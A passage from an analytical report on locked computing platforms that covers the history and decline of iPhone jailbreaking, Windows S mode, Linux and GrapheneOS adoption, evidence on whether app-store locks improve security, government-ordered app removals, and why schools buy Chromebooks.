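A store with more popular apps would be a better test. Suppose several of them were cheaper there or available nowhere else, and people could install the store in six steps. If people still ignored it, the most likely explanation would be contentment or habit. If many people used it, that would suggest the earlier low figures had more to do with Apple's terms than with its customers' preferences. Japan and Brazil give some reason to doubt that a 5% commission will be enough to attract the apps, since both started with one, but those markets had been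 open for only weeks or months when Epic opened its stores there.

Why people leave the App Store will matter as much as how many leave. A company with a popular free app could now take it out of the App Store and offer it only elsewhere, and people who relied on it would have to follow. This would be the kind of pressure Gruber worried about, though it would look like a mass rejection of Apple's store. Researchers could check whether those people went on to install other apps from the new store or never opened it again. According to stol.it's *Apple nimmt nach EU-Strafe Änderungen im App-Store vor*, the Commission has said it will closely watch how Apple applies the terms. If the Commission also published the install counts it already collects, outsiders could stop relying on the stores' own claims.

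## Jailbreaking, rooting and the platforms that stayed open

Millions of iPhone owners jailbroke their phones long before any law required Apple to open them. They risked ruining an expensive phone and losing their warranty, so their behavior is better evidence of discontent than a survey answer, which carries no such risk. Jailbreaking has since become very rare. Nearly everyone may have come to accept the lock, but it has also become much harder to break, and a modified phone is less useful than it used to be.

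### How many people jailbroke their phones

The first iPhone, which went on sale in June 2007, ran only Apple's programs and had no games or copy-and-paste. Hackers got into its software within a day or two, according to Vice's *The Life, Death, and Legacy of iPhone Jailbreaking*, a history written for the phone's tenth anniversary. One of them, a student called David Wang, wrote 74-step instructions for Windows users. By October, owners could jailbreak the phone by visiting a website.

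In February 2008, the programmer Jay Freeman released Cydia, an app store for jailbroken phones, a few months before Apple opened its own. In 2020, while suing Apple, Freeman estimated that more than half of early iPhone customers had jailbroken their phones to use Cydia (MacRumors, *Unauthorized App Store Cydia Sues Apple for Anticompetitive Behavior*, 2020). In 2009 he had claimed that about 4 million devices had Cydia, a tenth of those sold. Both figures could be right, because the earliest buyers probably included more enthusiasts. At a conference covered by Cult of Mac (2012), Freeman said that about 1.5 million people opened Cydia each day and that its developers had earned an estimated $8 million the year before.

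The busiest days for jailbreaking came in February 2013, when hackers released a tool called evasi0n. MacRumors (2013) reports that Cydia counted 6.9 million devices after four days: 5.15 million iPhones, 1.35 million iPads and 400,000 iPod Touches. A popular tool from 2011 had drawn 1.4 million downloads in nine days. Freeman attributed the surge to the long wait, since hackers had taken 136 days to break that version of Apple's system. iClarified's *18 Million Devices Were Jailbroken Before Apple Blocked Evasi0n With iOS 6.1.3* (2013) puts the total at 18.2 million after six weeks. Apple then released an update that blocked the tool. Business Insider's *The Latest Jailbreak Statistics Are Jaw-Dropping* reports that Cydia had roughly 23 million users a month around that time.

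Within a few years Cydia was fading. Two major sources of its software closed in November 2017, as MacRumors' *Two Major Cydia Repositories Shut Down as Jailbreaking Fades in Popularity* (2017) reported, and Freeman stopped selling software through Cydia in December 2018. His company sued Apple two years later, claiming that an illegal monopoly had nearly destroyed its business. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case in *SaurikIT, LLC v. Apple, Inc* (2023), mainly because the company was complaining about terms that dated from 2008 and the law gave it four years to sue. Judge Desai, dissenting in part, would have let the company try to prove that Apple had kept tightening its agreements with developers. The courts therefore never decided how far Apple's conduct, rather than its customers' contentment, caused Cydia's decline.

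The most recent estimates of how many phones people have modified come from Zimperium's *Catch Me If You Can* (2025) and Jamf's *Security 360* (2026). Both companies sell security software to employers.

| Date | Share of devices | Devices counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | About 10% | iPhones and iPod Touches sold | Freeman |
| 2010 | 6% to 12% | Apple mobile devices running Cydia at any one time | Cult of Mac |
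| 2013 | Just under 5% | Apple mobile devices ever sold | Business Insider |
| Early 2025 | 0.04% of iPhones, 0.25% of Android phones | Devices of business customers | Zimperium |
| End of 2025 | 0.12% | iPhones and Android devices used for work | Jamf |

The 2013 figure is too low as a share of devices in use, because people had already stopped using many of the 500 million that Apple had sold. The recent figures are probably too low as well, because people have good reason to keep a jailbroken phone away from their employer, and some rooting tools evade detection software. But even if only one in ten jailbroken iPhones showed up in Zimperium's data, the true share would be 0.4%, less than a tenth of the 2013 level.

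### What jailbreakers wanted

When Freeman sued Apple in 2020, he argued that owners have a moral right to do as they please with their own phones, according to MacRumors. Many of his customers jailbroke their phones to get specific features, such as a new look for the home screen, an ad-blocker or copy-and-paste. In China, over half of iPhone 3GS phones were jailbroken, largely so that they would work on local networks that didn't yet officially support them, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's iPhone takes 80 percent of China's booming premium phone market*.

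Others wanted paid apps for free. Chao, Ho and colleagues (2013), in *To Root or Not to Root?*, tried to measure that motive with a conjoint survey, in which people choose between imaginary products whose features vary at random. They gave it to 328 students in Hong Kong and 242 in Shanghai in the last 15 minutes of class. In each of 16 rounds, students chose an iPhone 5, one of two Android phones, a basic Nokia or none of them. The prices of the phones, paid apps and jailbreaking varied, as did the phones' screens and cameras. Students who picked a smartphone also said whether they would jailbreak it.

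In simplified form, the researchers' model has a student jailbreak a phone when

*S* > *f* + *ρ*

where *S* is the value of getting paid apps for free, *f* is what the jailbreak costs in money, and *ρ* is every other cost, including guilt, effort and the fear of ruining the phone. Having estimated these values, the researchers could predict what would happen if prices changed. At the going prices, the model has 65% of smartphone users in Hong Kong and 75% in Shanghai jailbreaking. If all apps were free, the shares would fall to 19% and 23%. Chao and colleagues conclude that people jailbroke mainly to avoid paying for apps.

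But the researchers had told the students to think of jailbreaking as a way to download paid apps for free, which steered their answers towards jailbreaking. The model's predictions are also far higher than the share of students who had actually jailbroken a phone, which was only 13% in Hong Kong and 29% in Shanghai. An imaginary jailbreak takes no time and can't break anything, so the gap suggests that many people who liked the idea of free apps wouldn't go to the trouble of getting them.

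The students' actual behavior is better evidence of the motive for jailbreaking. In Hong Kong, those who had recently used BitTorrent, a file-sharing program popular for pirated films and music, had about three times the odds of having jailbroken a phone (*e*^1.11 ≈ 3.0). In Shanghai, they had 2.5 times the odds. Some of that difference may reflect technical skill rather than an interest in piracy.

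The study also concludes that free apps mattered more to Android users than to iPhone users. Making only Android apps free cuts predicted jailbreaking in Hong Kong by 39 percentage points, while making only iPhone apps free cuts it by 8. However, about 81% of the smartphone users in the model had Android phones. Dividing each fall by that system's share of users narrows the gap, to roughly 49 points among Android users and 40 among iPhone users.

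The price of a jailbreak was a minor obstacle. Making it free instead of HK$50 (about US$6) raises the predicted share of jailbreakers in Hong Kong by less than one percentage point, and also removing *ρ* raises it by another 11. Chao and colleagues call *ρ* a "moral cost" and suggest that Apple should have likened jailbreaking to betraying Steve Jobs. But *ρ* also covers effort and fear, so the students may have held back out of worry for their phones rather than on moral grounds.

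The US Copyright Office made jailbreaking a phone legal in 2010. Publishers and record companies opposed renewing that permission in 2012 because of piracy, but the office replied that they "did not demonstrate any significant relationship between jailbreaking and piracy." Cydia's sales show that some jailbreakers were willing to pay. Most jailbreakers seem to have wanted particular things, such as free games or a better home screen, rather than control for its own sake. Such users may go back to a locked phone as soon as it offers what they were missing.

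### Why so few people do it now

Apple eventually supplied much of what was missing. Control Center, its panel of quick settings, arrived in 2013, about five years after a similar jailbreak add-on, and third-party keyboards followed in 2014. By 2017, Freeman had stopped recommending jailbreaking. He told Vice that it had once offered "killer features" that were nearly reason enough to own an iPhone, but now brought only "a small minor modification". Apple didn't let owners leave gaps between app icons until 2024. Jailbreaking had become rare long before then, while the locked iPhone still lacked features that people had once jailbroken their phones to get.

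Meanwhile, iPhones became much harder to jailbreak. In 2016, Apple's head of security said that a jailbreak now required between five and ten separate flaws. Such flaws had become valuable, and some of the hackers who could find them had taken jobs with Apple or with security firms. That December, Luca Todesco, a 19-year-old in Italy, jailbroke a Vice reporter's new iPhone. He had no plans to release the method, which was worth perhaps $1 million, so ordinary owners couldn't have used it even if they wanted to. In a post from the same period quoted by Redmond Pie, Freeman described jailbreaking as "broken and painful and awkwardly dangerous".

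China's jailbreaking figures, which come from the analytics firm Umeng, allow a rough test of these explanations. The early ones are hard to believe. The jailbroken share was 34.6% of iPhones in March 2011, according to The Next Web's *One of every three iPhones in China is Jailbroken* (2011), but 51% of Apple's mobile devices in the following quarter. It then fell to 42% in 2012 and about 13% by the end of 2013. Ubergizmo (2012) suggested that people had begun to buy apps because Apple now accepted local bank cards. Xiang (2014) attributed the decline to official sales of new iPhones and to owners who updated their phones themselves. Fortune (2014) quoted Umeng as saying that users were "becoming aware of the security risks".

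Apple's newest system, iOS 7, also had no jailbreak until late December 2013. If that had been the main reason for the year's fall, jailbreaking should have recovered strongly once one appeared. TechNode (2014) reports a rate of only about 15% for the first three months of 2014, compared with over 30% a year earlier. Three months is a short time, and some Chinese users could by then get pirated apps without jailbreaking. Still, the weak recovery suggests many people had lost interest or found an easier way to get what they wanted.

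### When a bank refuses a modified phone

A third explanation is that people who could still break the lock risked losing access to apps and data if they did. Google's payment service refused rooted phones from 2015, and in 2016 the maker of Pokémon Go shut out both rooted and jailbroken phones to prevent cheating. Many banking apps do the same. Android apps can rely on remote attestation through Google's Play Integrity, whereas iPhone apps mostly have to look for signs of a jailbreak themselves. Jamf reports that employers' access rules kept the jailbroken devices it detected from reaching company data.

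One app's refusal to run can be enough to deter an owner from modifying a phone. Suppose someone relies on ten apps, each with an independent 5% chance of rejecting a modified phone. The chance that at least one rejects it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If it is the banking app, the owner may need a second phone. An app that works today may also start checking for modifications next month, so the owner can't be sure in advance which apps will keep working.

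Any service loses less by refusing modified phones when fewer people use them, and a bank loses little. If Zimperium's figure of one Android phone in 400 holds for its customers, a bank with a million Android users turns away about 2,500 of them. It avoids some fraud and support calls, and few of the 2,500 are likely to change banks over it.

Attestation came too late to explain why jailbreaking fell in China in 2013, and it probably contributed little to the iPhone's later decline, since Freeman already considered jailbreaking basically over in 2017. It might explain why there has been no revival. A comparison of the two systems also suggests that the strength of the lock matters more. Android owners have less reason to modify their phones, because they can sideload apps without rooting, and Google gives services a better way to detect those who do. Yet rooted Android phones are about six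 times as common as jailbroken iPhones in Zimperium's data. The most obvious reason is that many Android manufacturers let owners unlock the bootloader, while Apple tries to fix every flaw that would let them in. (The two groups of owners may differ in other ways, such as where they live.)

These causes also reinforced each other. Freeman described a "death spiral", in which fewer jailbreakers attract fewer developers, who make fewer things worth jailbreaking for. If every 100 people who leave cause another 80 to follow, those 80 cause another 64, and so on, an initial loss of 100 grows to 100 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 500. Apple's new features or tougher locks could therefore have caused a collapse even if they directly led relatively few people to stop jailbreaking.

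Better data could separate the explanations. If new features were responsible, people who used a particular add-on should have stopped jailbreaking when Apple copied it, even on phones that were still easy to break. If difficulty was the main deterrent, jailbreaking should have revived on the iPhone X and older models after 2019, when a hacker published a flaw in their Boot ROM that Apple can't repair on phones it has already sold. Researchers could check this by comparing the iPhone X with the models released a year later, which don't have the flaw. To measure the effect of attestation, they would need to know how many customers restored their phones to normal after their bank began refusing modified ones. The companies that detect such phones may already have much of this information, but they mostly publish totals.

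### Why Windows and the Mac stayed open

Personal computers had decades of outside software before anyone tried to lock them. The iPhone's lock took nothing away from its first buyers, because it had no outside apps yet. A similar lock on Windows would have stopped accounting programs, games and companies' in-house tools from running. Apple has a further reason to keep the Mac open, because developers write iPhone apps on Macs and need to run unapproved code.

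In 2012, Microsoft released Windows RT, a locked version of Windows for tablets such as the Surface RT. It ran Microsoft's own desktop programs, including Office, but users could install other programs only from Microsoft's store. It looked almost the same as ordinary Windows, so buyers could easily expect their old programs to work. In 2013, Microsoft wrote off $900 million on unsold Surface RT tablets and their accessories, and it never offered Windows 10 for them. The lock's effect on sales is hard to isolate, because the tablets used a different type of processor and couldn't have run most existing Windows programs even without the lock. They also competed with the iPad, which was just as locked but had many more apps.

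Microsoft tried again in 2017 with Windows 10 S, which also ran only apps from Microsoft's store, but came on ordinary laptops whose owners could switch to full Windows. Microsoft later turned it into a setting called S mode, which it still offers on some Windows 11 computers. Switching to full Windows is free and takes a few clicks, but owners can't switch back. In early 2018, the journalist Brad Sams published Microsoft's figures for Windows 10 S laptops sold by other manufacturers. About 60% of their users had stayed on Windows 10 S. Of those who switched, 60% did so within a day of getting the laptop.

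About 40% of those laptop owners removed the lock, and roughly a quarter of all the owners did so on the first day. By one store owner's account, alternative stores have well under 1% of iPhone app distribution. The laptop owners could remove the lock easily and then install a great deal of familiar software, including Google's Chrome browser, which Microsoft's store didn't carry. The iPhone owners had neither advantage. But most of the laptop owners kept the lock, though they could have removed it too. Some may have liked it, and others may never have tried to install anything it blocked. The laptop figures cover only the first months of a few models.

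### Linux, the Steam Deck and GrapheneOS

Some people choose a system with no lock. StatCounter put desktop Linux at 5.66% of desktop use in October. Most computers come with Windows or macOS, so many of these users had to install Linux themselves. They may have wanted privacy, a free system for an old laptop or good programming tools, and the figure doesn't show how many cared about being able to run unapproved software.

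The Steam Deck, a handheld games machine from Valve, brought Linux to people who had never looked for it. It starts in a simple menu built around Valve's store, Steam, but the owner can switch to an ordinary desktop and install other programs, or even replace the whole system with Windows. Valve has said only that it has sold "multiple millions". The research firm IDC estimated that companies shipped about six million handheld gaming PCs of all brands from 2022 to 2024. By comparison, Nintendo has sold over 150 million of its original Switch, a locked console. In October 2025, Linux ran on more than 3% of the computers in Valve's monthly survey of Steam users for the first time, and a little over a quarter of those ran the Steam Deck's system. People who bought a Steam Deck to play games, or who bought an iPhone, didn't necessarily choose the device for how open or locked it was.

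GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android that some banking apps won't run on, attracts a different kind of user. The owner of a Google Pixel phone unlocks the bootloader, installs GrapheneOS and locks the bootloader again. The phone then checks its system against GrapheneOS's key instead of Google's. The GrapheneOS developers advise against rooting because they want malicious apps to have as little power as possible. They have estimated that it has a few hundred thousand users. If there are 300,000, that is one user for every 10,000 Android devices.

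People who install GrapheneOS leave the manufacturer's system because they want more security, but they still let someone else control the locks on their phones. Apple and Google usually present control as something owners give up to be safe, whereas these users want to choose who protects them. Zittrain had hoped that communities with a public purpose, rather than a single company, would control such locks, and GrapheneOS, which a nonprofit foundation supports, comes fairly close. Services that rely on Google's verdict may still treat a GrapheneOS phone as less trustworthy than an old Android phone that no longer gets security updates.

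### Whether a few leavers protect everyone else

People who never jailbreak a phone may still benefit from those who do. Jailbreakers invented features that Apple later gave to everyone, and they showed that people wanted outside apps before Apple allowed any. Wang hopes they influenced Apple's decision to allow them, but admits he doesn't know how much Apple had already planned. Jailbreakers also helped make the locked iPhone good enough that most people had no reason to leave it. Once people had the features they wanted, much of the demand for a way around Apple's restrictions disappeared.

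An open alternative can also discourage a company from locking down its platform further. In 2012, when Microsoft added an app store to Windows, Valve's head, Gabe Newell, called Windows 8 a "catastrophe" for the PC business and described supporting Linux as a "hedging strategy". Valve feared depending on a company that might one day control which games people could install. Over the next decade it paid for software that lets Windows games run on Linux, and that work led to the Steam Deck. If Microsoft locked down Windows now, gamers could switch to Linux. Most of them have never used it, but they would have that option because of Valve and the small group of Linux users who kept the system going.

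An alternative operating system can survive with a tiny share of phone owners if it has enough users to fund its upkeep. If a project costs $1 million a year and the average user gives $5, 200,000 users can support it. But banks and app makers look at the share of their customers who use it, and they can ignore one customer in 10,000, however many such customers there are in the world. GrapheneOS can therefore survive for years while its users lose access to one service after another.

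The rest of the public is protected only if they could switch to an open platform too when they needed to. Someone who disliked a new restriction in Windows could try Linux for free on the same computer, and go back if it didn't suit them. An iPhone owner in the same position would have to buy another phone, replace any paid apps and find out whether their bank's app would still open.

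## Whether the lock delivers the security

Whether a lock makes users safer depends on the threat. Restricting where apps can come from works best against malware that a criminal tricks the owner into installing, because the phone blocks the app even if the owner trusts it. It protects less against fraud inside apps that the manufacturer has approved. It also lets the manufacturer block harmless apps, which the company may do for its own benefit or at a government's request.

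Some attacks involve no app. Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli firm NSO Group sells to governments, has entered iPhones through flaws in Apple's software, in some cases without the owner tapping anything. CPO Magazine considered iPhones as exposed to such attacks as other phones, and noted that criminals can also trick iPhone owners by email or text. Apple agrees that governments' spyware typically doesn't arrive through apps. The start-up checks on the operating system help, because spyware that alters the system may not survive a restart. But a phone could keep those checks and still let its owner install apps from anywhere.

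### Where "15 to 47 times" comes from

In its October 2021 paper, Apple wrote that Android devices had 15 to 47 times more malware infections than iPhones over the previous four years. It cited two annual reports by Nokia, which sells security software to network operators. According to Nokia (2018) and Nokia (2020), this software monitored the traffic of more than 150 million devices. The table breaks down the infections it found by type of device. Its figures come from Security Magazine's *Infected IoT device numbers grow 100% in a year* (2020) and, for iPhones, Android Authority's *Tim Cook says Android has more malware than iOS, blames side-loading* (2021).

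| Type of device | Share of infections, 2019 report | Share of infections, 2020 report |
|---|---|---|
| Android devices | 47.15% | 26.64% |
| Windows PCs | 35.82% | 38.92% |
| Other connected devices, such as home cameras | 16.17% | 32.72% |
| iPhones | Under 1% | 1.7% |

Apple seems to have divided Android's share by the iPhone's. In the earlier report, 47.15 ÷ 1 is about 47, though the other rows leave at most 0.86% for iPhones, so the ratio should have been at least 55. In the later report, 26.64 ÷ 1.7 is just under 16. Apple's Tim Cook used the 47 figure in an interview in June 2021, eight months after Nokia had published the later report.

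Both ratios overstate how much likelier an Android phone was to be infected than an iPhone, because Android phones are more common. If the monitored networks had three Android phones for every iPhone, each Android phone was about 5 to 16 times as likely to be infected. If they had nine, it was about 2 to 5 times as likely. The ratio is also unstable because infected iPhones were so rare. A surge in infected cameras explains part of the fall in Android's share, but not the change in the ratio, because the surge would have shrunk the iPhone's share in the same proportion.

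The absolute risk was small on both Android and iPhones. Security Magazine reports an average monthly infection rate of 0.23% in mobile networks in 2020. At that rate, 2,300 of every million devices would be infected, including about 610 Android devices and 40 iPhones.

Even a true difference in risk between locked and open systems wouldn't show how much the lock contributes. Nokia Bell Labs' *Banking malware threats surging as mobile banking increases* (2021) says criminals target Android because it is widely used and because it is open to developers. A locked system with Android's market share would still attract more criminals than one with few users.

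A more relevant figure from Apple is that, in 2018, Android devices that installed apps from outside Google Play were eight times as likely to have a potentially harmful app as those that didn't. Both groups used Android, so differences between Apple's and Google's systems can't explain the gap. Differences between owners still might, since someone who looks for pirated games probably takes other risks too.

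### Google's figures and the parental-control study

Google (2025) reported 50 times as much malware from sideloading sources as from Google Play, but this figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what Google counted. If it counted installations, and one in 10,000 from Google Play is malicious, then 50 in 10,000 sideloaded installations are malicious and the other 99.5% are harmless. If it counted distinct malicious apps, a criminal could produce the same ratio by repackaging one program 50 times, without infecting more people.

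Google also decides what counts as malware. creatonez, a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, quotes Google's figure of over 90 times more malware from sideloading than from Google Play, and replies that elderly people's phones fill up with pop-up ads from apps that all came from Google Play. A higher ratio could mean that sideloading had become more dangerous, that Google had cleaned up its own store, or that it had changed its definition of malware.

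Maier, Tanczer and Klausner (2025), in *Surveillance Disguised as Protection*, studied the apps themselves instead of counting infections. They compared 20 parental-control apps from Google Play with 20 that parents can get only by sideloading. They chose the sideloaded apps by searching the web as a parent might and taking those whose websites had the most visits. They examined the apps' code, used each one for about half an hour on a test device and recorded what it sent over the network.

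| Finding | Sideloaded apps | Google Play apps |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of permissions requested | 44.4 | 34.9 |
| Average number that Android classes as dangerous | 21 | 11.8 |
| Apps that disguised their name | 17 of 20 | None |
| Apps found without standard encryption for data they sent | 3 | None |
| Average number of trackers, such as analytics tools | 1.8 | 4.2 |

Eight of the sideloaded apps matched a list of known stalkerware, software that people use to spy on a partner or someone else without their knowledge. Many were disguised as part of the phone's system, with names like "WiFi Service". Twelve were advertised as able to monitor dating apps, whose users are supposed to be adults. Because the person who installs such an app is usually spying on someone else, a warning screen doesn't protect the victim, but a lock that neither of them can remove does.

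Google Play did better in this comparison partly because it bans apps that hide. Some of the sideloaded apps aren't in the store for the same reason, so the study can't show how risky an ordinary sideloaded app is. But the store's apps had more than twice as many trackers, and four apps available there matched the stalkerware list, including Life360, a location-sharing app with over 100 million downloads. The list doesn't separate apps made for spying from ordinary ones that people can misuse.

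Google's malware scanner, Play Protect, can also block sideloaded apps, but it is a weaker barrier than a lock. It flagged 13 of the 20 apps and missed three that were on the stalkerware list. Seventeen of the vendors told customers to turn Play Protect off.

### Singapore's trial of a narrower block

Phones can also block only the sideloaded apps that request permissions useful to criminals. Apple's paper describes a banking trojan called BlackRock that posed as the audio app Clubhouse and requested the accessibility permission, which is meant for apps that help disabled people use a phone. With that permission, it could grant itself others, place a fake login page over a banking app and read the codes that banks send by text message.

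In February 2024, Google and Singapore's Cyber Security Agency began a trial in which Play Protect blocked some apps that people tried to install from a browser, messaging app or file manager. It blocked those that asked to read text messages or notifications, or to use the accessibility permission. Later that year, Google said it had blocked nearly 900,000 high-risk installations in Singapore.

That number is a count of blocked attempts, not of frauds prevented. Someone who tried five times may have been counted five times, and some of the apps were probably harmless. Maier and colleagues found that all 20 sideloaded parental-control apps used the accessibility permission, but so did 14 of the 20 on Google Play. To estimate the benefit, researchers would have to compare losses to malware in Singapore with losses somewhere similar that had no block. That would be difficult because in 2023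 Singapore's banks had begun shutting out customers whose phones contained risky sideloaded apps.

### What the court found in Epic v. Apple

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined the lock's effect on security more closely when Epic sued Apple. Epic's expert, Mickens, defined security narrowly as preventing an app from stealing data or doing things the owner hasn't authorized. Apple's expert, Rubin, also included privacy, reliability, and protection from fraud and offensive content.

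Judge Gonzalez Rogers listed four defenses against malware on the iPhone. Apple scans for known malware, makes developers sign their code with a certificate, confines each app in a sandbox and reviews apps before they enter the store. Only the review depends on how apps reach the phone. Mickens therefore argued that the operating system already provided the important protections and that Apple didn't need to control distribution.

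The judge disagreed because malware can trick owners into granting permissions, as FakeSpy did. Apple's head of software, Craig Federighi, gave the example of malware that poses as a dating app, gets the owner's permission to see their photos, then encrypts them and demands a ransom. A human reviewer can check that an app does what its description promises and ask why a tic-tac-toe game needs the camera. Epic didn't explain how an operating system could do the same.

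One of the cases in Apple's paper supports both experts. Goontact was spyware that criminals persuaded people to install during adult video chats. It got onto iPhones without App Store review, through the certificates that Apple gives companies for their employees' apps. On Android, it took text messages, photos, contacts and location, but on the iPhone it got only contacts and a device identifier, so the operating system's defenses worked without the review. But the contacts were enough for blackmail, because the criminals had recorded the victims and threatened to send the video to the victims' contacts.

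The judge concluded that central distribution increases security in the narrow sense, "primarily by thwarting social engineering attacks", which deceive people rather than exploit flaws in software. She reasoned that a criminal needs only one careless store, and that apps might not be reviewed at all if people could download them from any website. Even Mickens had called completely unrestricted distribution "absolute mayhem". She found the benefits of review less disputed for security in the broad sense, especially for privacy. Large developers, who gain most from leaving the App Store, are unlikely to sell malware but quite likely to make money from their users' data.

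The judge in Epic v. Apple called the error rate of Apple's app review relatively small, although a former head of app review had put it at around 15% in 2015. That figure doesn't separate harmful apps that Apple approved from good ones it rejected. Apple also had limited means of stopping "Jekyll and Hyde" apps, which seem harmless during review and change afterwards. Epic showed that scams and objectionable apps had passed review, but the judge considered these examples anecdotal because nobody had shown how many such apps there would be without review.

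She declined to decide whether Android was less secure than the iPhone. Some industry reports found more malware on Android, while Mickens considered the two roughly equivalent. Android also had weaker sandboxing and didn't certify apps in the same way, so a difference in malware might have nothing to do with where people got their apps.

### The Mac as a counterexample

Epic's best example of a safe but open system was Apple's own Mac, which runs notarized apps from anywhere. Federighi testified that the Mac had a "malware problem" and that 110 instances of malware had got past its defenses in 2020. But Apple collected malware data only on the Mac, so he had no comparable iPhone figure. He had said in an earlier deposition that he had no data on the relative rates of malware on the two devices, and Apple had always told customers the Mac was safe. The judge suspected him of "stretching the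 truth for the sake of the argument" and gave this testimony little weight.

She added that if the Mac really was less secure, that might be because its notarization relied on automated scanning, and that Apple could add human review without becoming the only distributor. Apple had considered something close to this when it designed the iPhone. An internal document described signing apps and choosing where to distribute them as separate decisions.

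Apple's arrangement for alternative stores in the EU is similar to what she described, because notarization there includes human review. Any harm from those stores would be hard to detect in national figures. If they had 0.5% of downloads and each download were eight times as risky as one from the App Store, total infections would rise by 3.5%, too little to notice when infected iPhones are so rare. Researchers would need to compare infection rates between people who use the stores and similar people who don't. Even if store users had no higher rate, that would be evidence for notarization, not for letting people install apps that nobody has checked.

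### When a security argument also protects revenue

Apple and Google know far more about their systems than judges and regulators do, and both earn money from the restrictions they defend. *"Security vs. Interoperability" Arguments* (Landis, Bietti and Park, 2025) offers outsiders a way to assess companies' security claims. It reviews 14 EU competition cases in which authorities made companies open a digital product to others, and sorts the companies' security objections into three types.

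An engineering objection is that opening the product safely would mean building something new. For example, WhatsApp can't exchange encrypted messages with another service until both have compatible encryption. A vetting objection is about whose software to allow on a device that can already run other companies' software. A hybrid objection involves both, as when Apple had to build a secure way for rival payment apps to use the iPhone's contactless chip and decide which companies to trust with it.

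Apple argues against sideloading mainly on the grounds that sideloaded apps aren't properly vetted. Technical reasoning alone can't settle that objection, because every company that vets software has already decided how much risk to tolerate. Landis and colleagues point out that an Xbox is much more restricted than a PC even though no fundamental difference in security requires it.

They ask four questions about each case. For sideloading on the iPhone, the answers are roughly as follows:

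1. **Does opening the product conflict with the company's financial interests?** Yes, because the lock protects Apple's commission.
2. **Does the security argument serve those interests?** Yes, but keeping malware out also protects owners.
3. **What would the company have to change?** Mostly its rules and prices. Apple had to build a way for other stores to install apps, but it already had reviewers and a notarization system.
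4. **What compromises had the company made before, and what new ones would it face?** Apple already accepted more risk on the Mac. In the EU, it chose to apply only some of its App Store rules to outside apps, and owners have to decide which other stores to trust.

Concern about malware doesn't fully explain Apple's fees and payment rules. In the EU, Apple used to charge developers €0.50 for each install above a million, and the first update a user installed in a new year counted as an install. If an app had three million users and needed only a security fix that year, its developer would have owed €1 million for delivering the fix to everyone. A company concerned only with security wouldn't discourage such updates. Apple has also said that its payment system keeps purchases safe, but it required apps to use the system only for digital goods, even though a stolen card number is just as dangerous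 when the goods are physical.

None of this proves that alternative stores are safe. Landis and colleagues warn against underestimating how hard it is to open a system securely, and against taking companies at their word. They leave it to regulators to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for more competition.

### Malware and scams with the gatekeeper's approval

The lock offers little protection when the approved store carries malware. In 2015, developers downloaded a tampered copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building iPhone apps, from an unofficial website. The tampered copy added malicious code, known as XcodeGhost, to the apps they made, and Apple's reviewers didn't notice. Android Authority reports that 2,500 infected apps reached the App Store and that over 120 million customers downloaded them. Apple cites the incident in its own favor, because it could remove the apps from the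 only store that distributed them.

That same summer, the security firm Palo Alto Networks and a group of Chinese iPhone enthusiasts found malware called KeyRaider on jailbroken iPhones. The malware was hidden in add-ons distributed through Cydia and had stolen the passwords of more than 225,000 Apple accounts. Two of the add-ons used the stolen accounts to let other jailbreakers download paid apps for free.

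KeyRaider could intercept passwords because jailbreaking had removed the phone's internal protections as well as its limit on app sources. The attack is good evidence against jailbreaking, but much weaker evidence against alternative app stores, which leave the sandbox in place. XcodeGhost reached hundreds of times as many people, though it did less harm to each.

Reviewers also approve apps that are harmful only because they overcharge. A Washington Post investigation, which Android Authority cited in 2021, found that almost 2% of the App Store's 1,000 highest-earning apps were scams, and Apple collected its commission on their sales. A malware scanner would not flag an app that merely charges too much for very little. People may also be less careful in a store that they believe somebody has checked. The judge in Epic's case said new developers benefit because iPhone owners download apps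 "freely and without care", but this habit also helps scammers whose apps pass review.

### Apps that governments want removed

Governments have already used app stores the way the EFF feared. In September 2021, as Russians began to vote in a parliamentary election, Apple and Google removed an app made by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The app told people which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party in their district. The Russian authorities had threatened to prosecute the companies' local employees. In April 2024, Apple removed WhatsApp and Threads from its Chinese store on the orders of China's internet regulator.

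Democratic governments make such requests too. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, after the US Justice Department demanded it. The app posed no threat to the phones it ran on, but officials said it put agents in danger. Its developer called it protected speech.

Google also complies with such demands, but they have less effect on Android. Russians with Android phones could still install the voting app from elsewhere, whereas iPhone owners who hadn't already downloaded it had no other ordinary way to get it. Alternative app stores wouldn't entirely solve this problem. As Landis and colleagues note, Apple requires these stores to handle government requests to remove apps, and Apple must still notarize every app they offer.

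## Managed computers at work and school

Companies and schools choose the restrictions on the laptops they issue to staff and pupils, so sales of these machines show what institutions want. Employees and pupils reveal their own views in other ways, such as by refusing to let an employer manage their personal phones, using banned software, or keeping a second device for private matters.

### Why schools chose Chromebooks

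Schools are the main customers for Chromebooks. Figures from the research firm Omdia imply that manufacturers shipped about 4.5 million of them in the first quarter of 2026, down from 5.1 million a year earlier. They shipped roughly 5 million in the second quarter, also fewer than the year before, according to the maker-by-maker figures in Cyprus Mail's *Global tablet market drops 10 per cent as component shortages bite* (2026). Expensive memory chips had made cheap laptops less profitable. The 2026 figures also looked weaker because a Japanese government program to replace school computers had helped raise shipments to 11 million in the first half of 2025, as Canalys reported. Pupils' opinions had little to do with these changes in shipments.

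Herold (2014) reported in Education Week that Chromebooks made up 35% of the computers and tablets US schools bought in the third quarter of 2014. Three years later they had 59.8% of the school market, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *Growth in U.S. K-12 Computing Market Cools, But Global Demand Stays Hot*. They are still the most popular laptops in American schools. Households have never bought them on the same scale. Education Week (2015) cited an estimate by the research firm Gartner that 60% of US Chromebook sales were for education, which left at most 40% for households and businesses combined.

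Chromebooks appealed to schools partly because they were cheap. CRN's *State Of The K-12 PC Market*, from around 2017, lists a popular school Chromebook at $200 and the cheapest MacBook Air at $849 after Apple's education discount. Equipping a school of 480 pupils would therefore cost $96,000 with Chromebooks and about $408,000 with MacBooks. Phil Maddocks, an analyst at Futuresource Consulting, said in a statement released with the 2014 sales figures that American districts also cared a great deal about "manageability". One technician can change the settings on thousands of Chromebooks from a web page. Pupils' files are mostly online, so the technician can erase a laptop in June and give it to another child in September. The start-up checks and the ban on outside programs also make malware less of a worry, provided the school disables developer mode.

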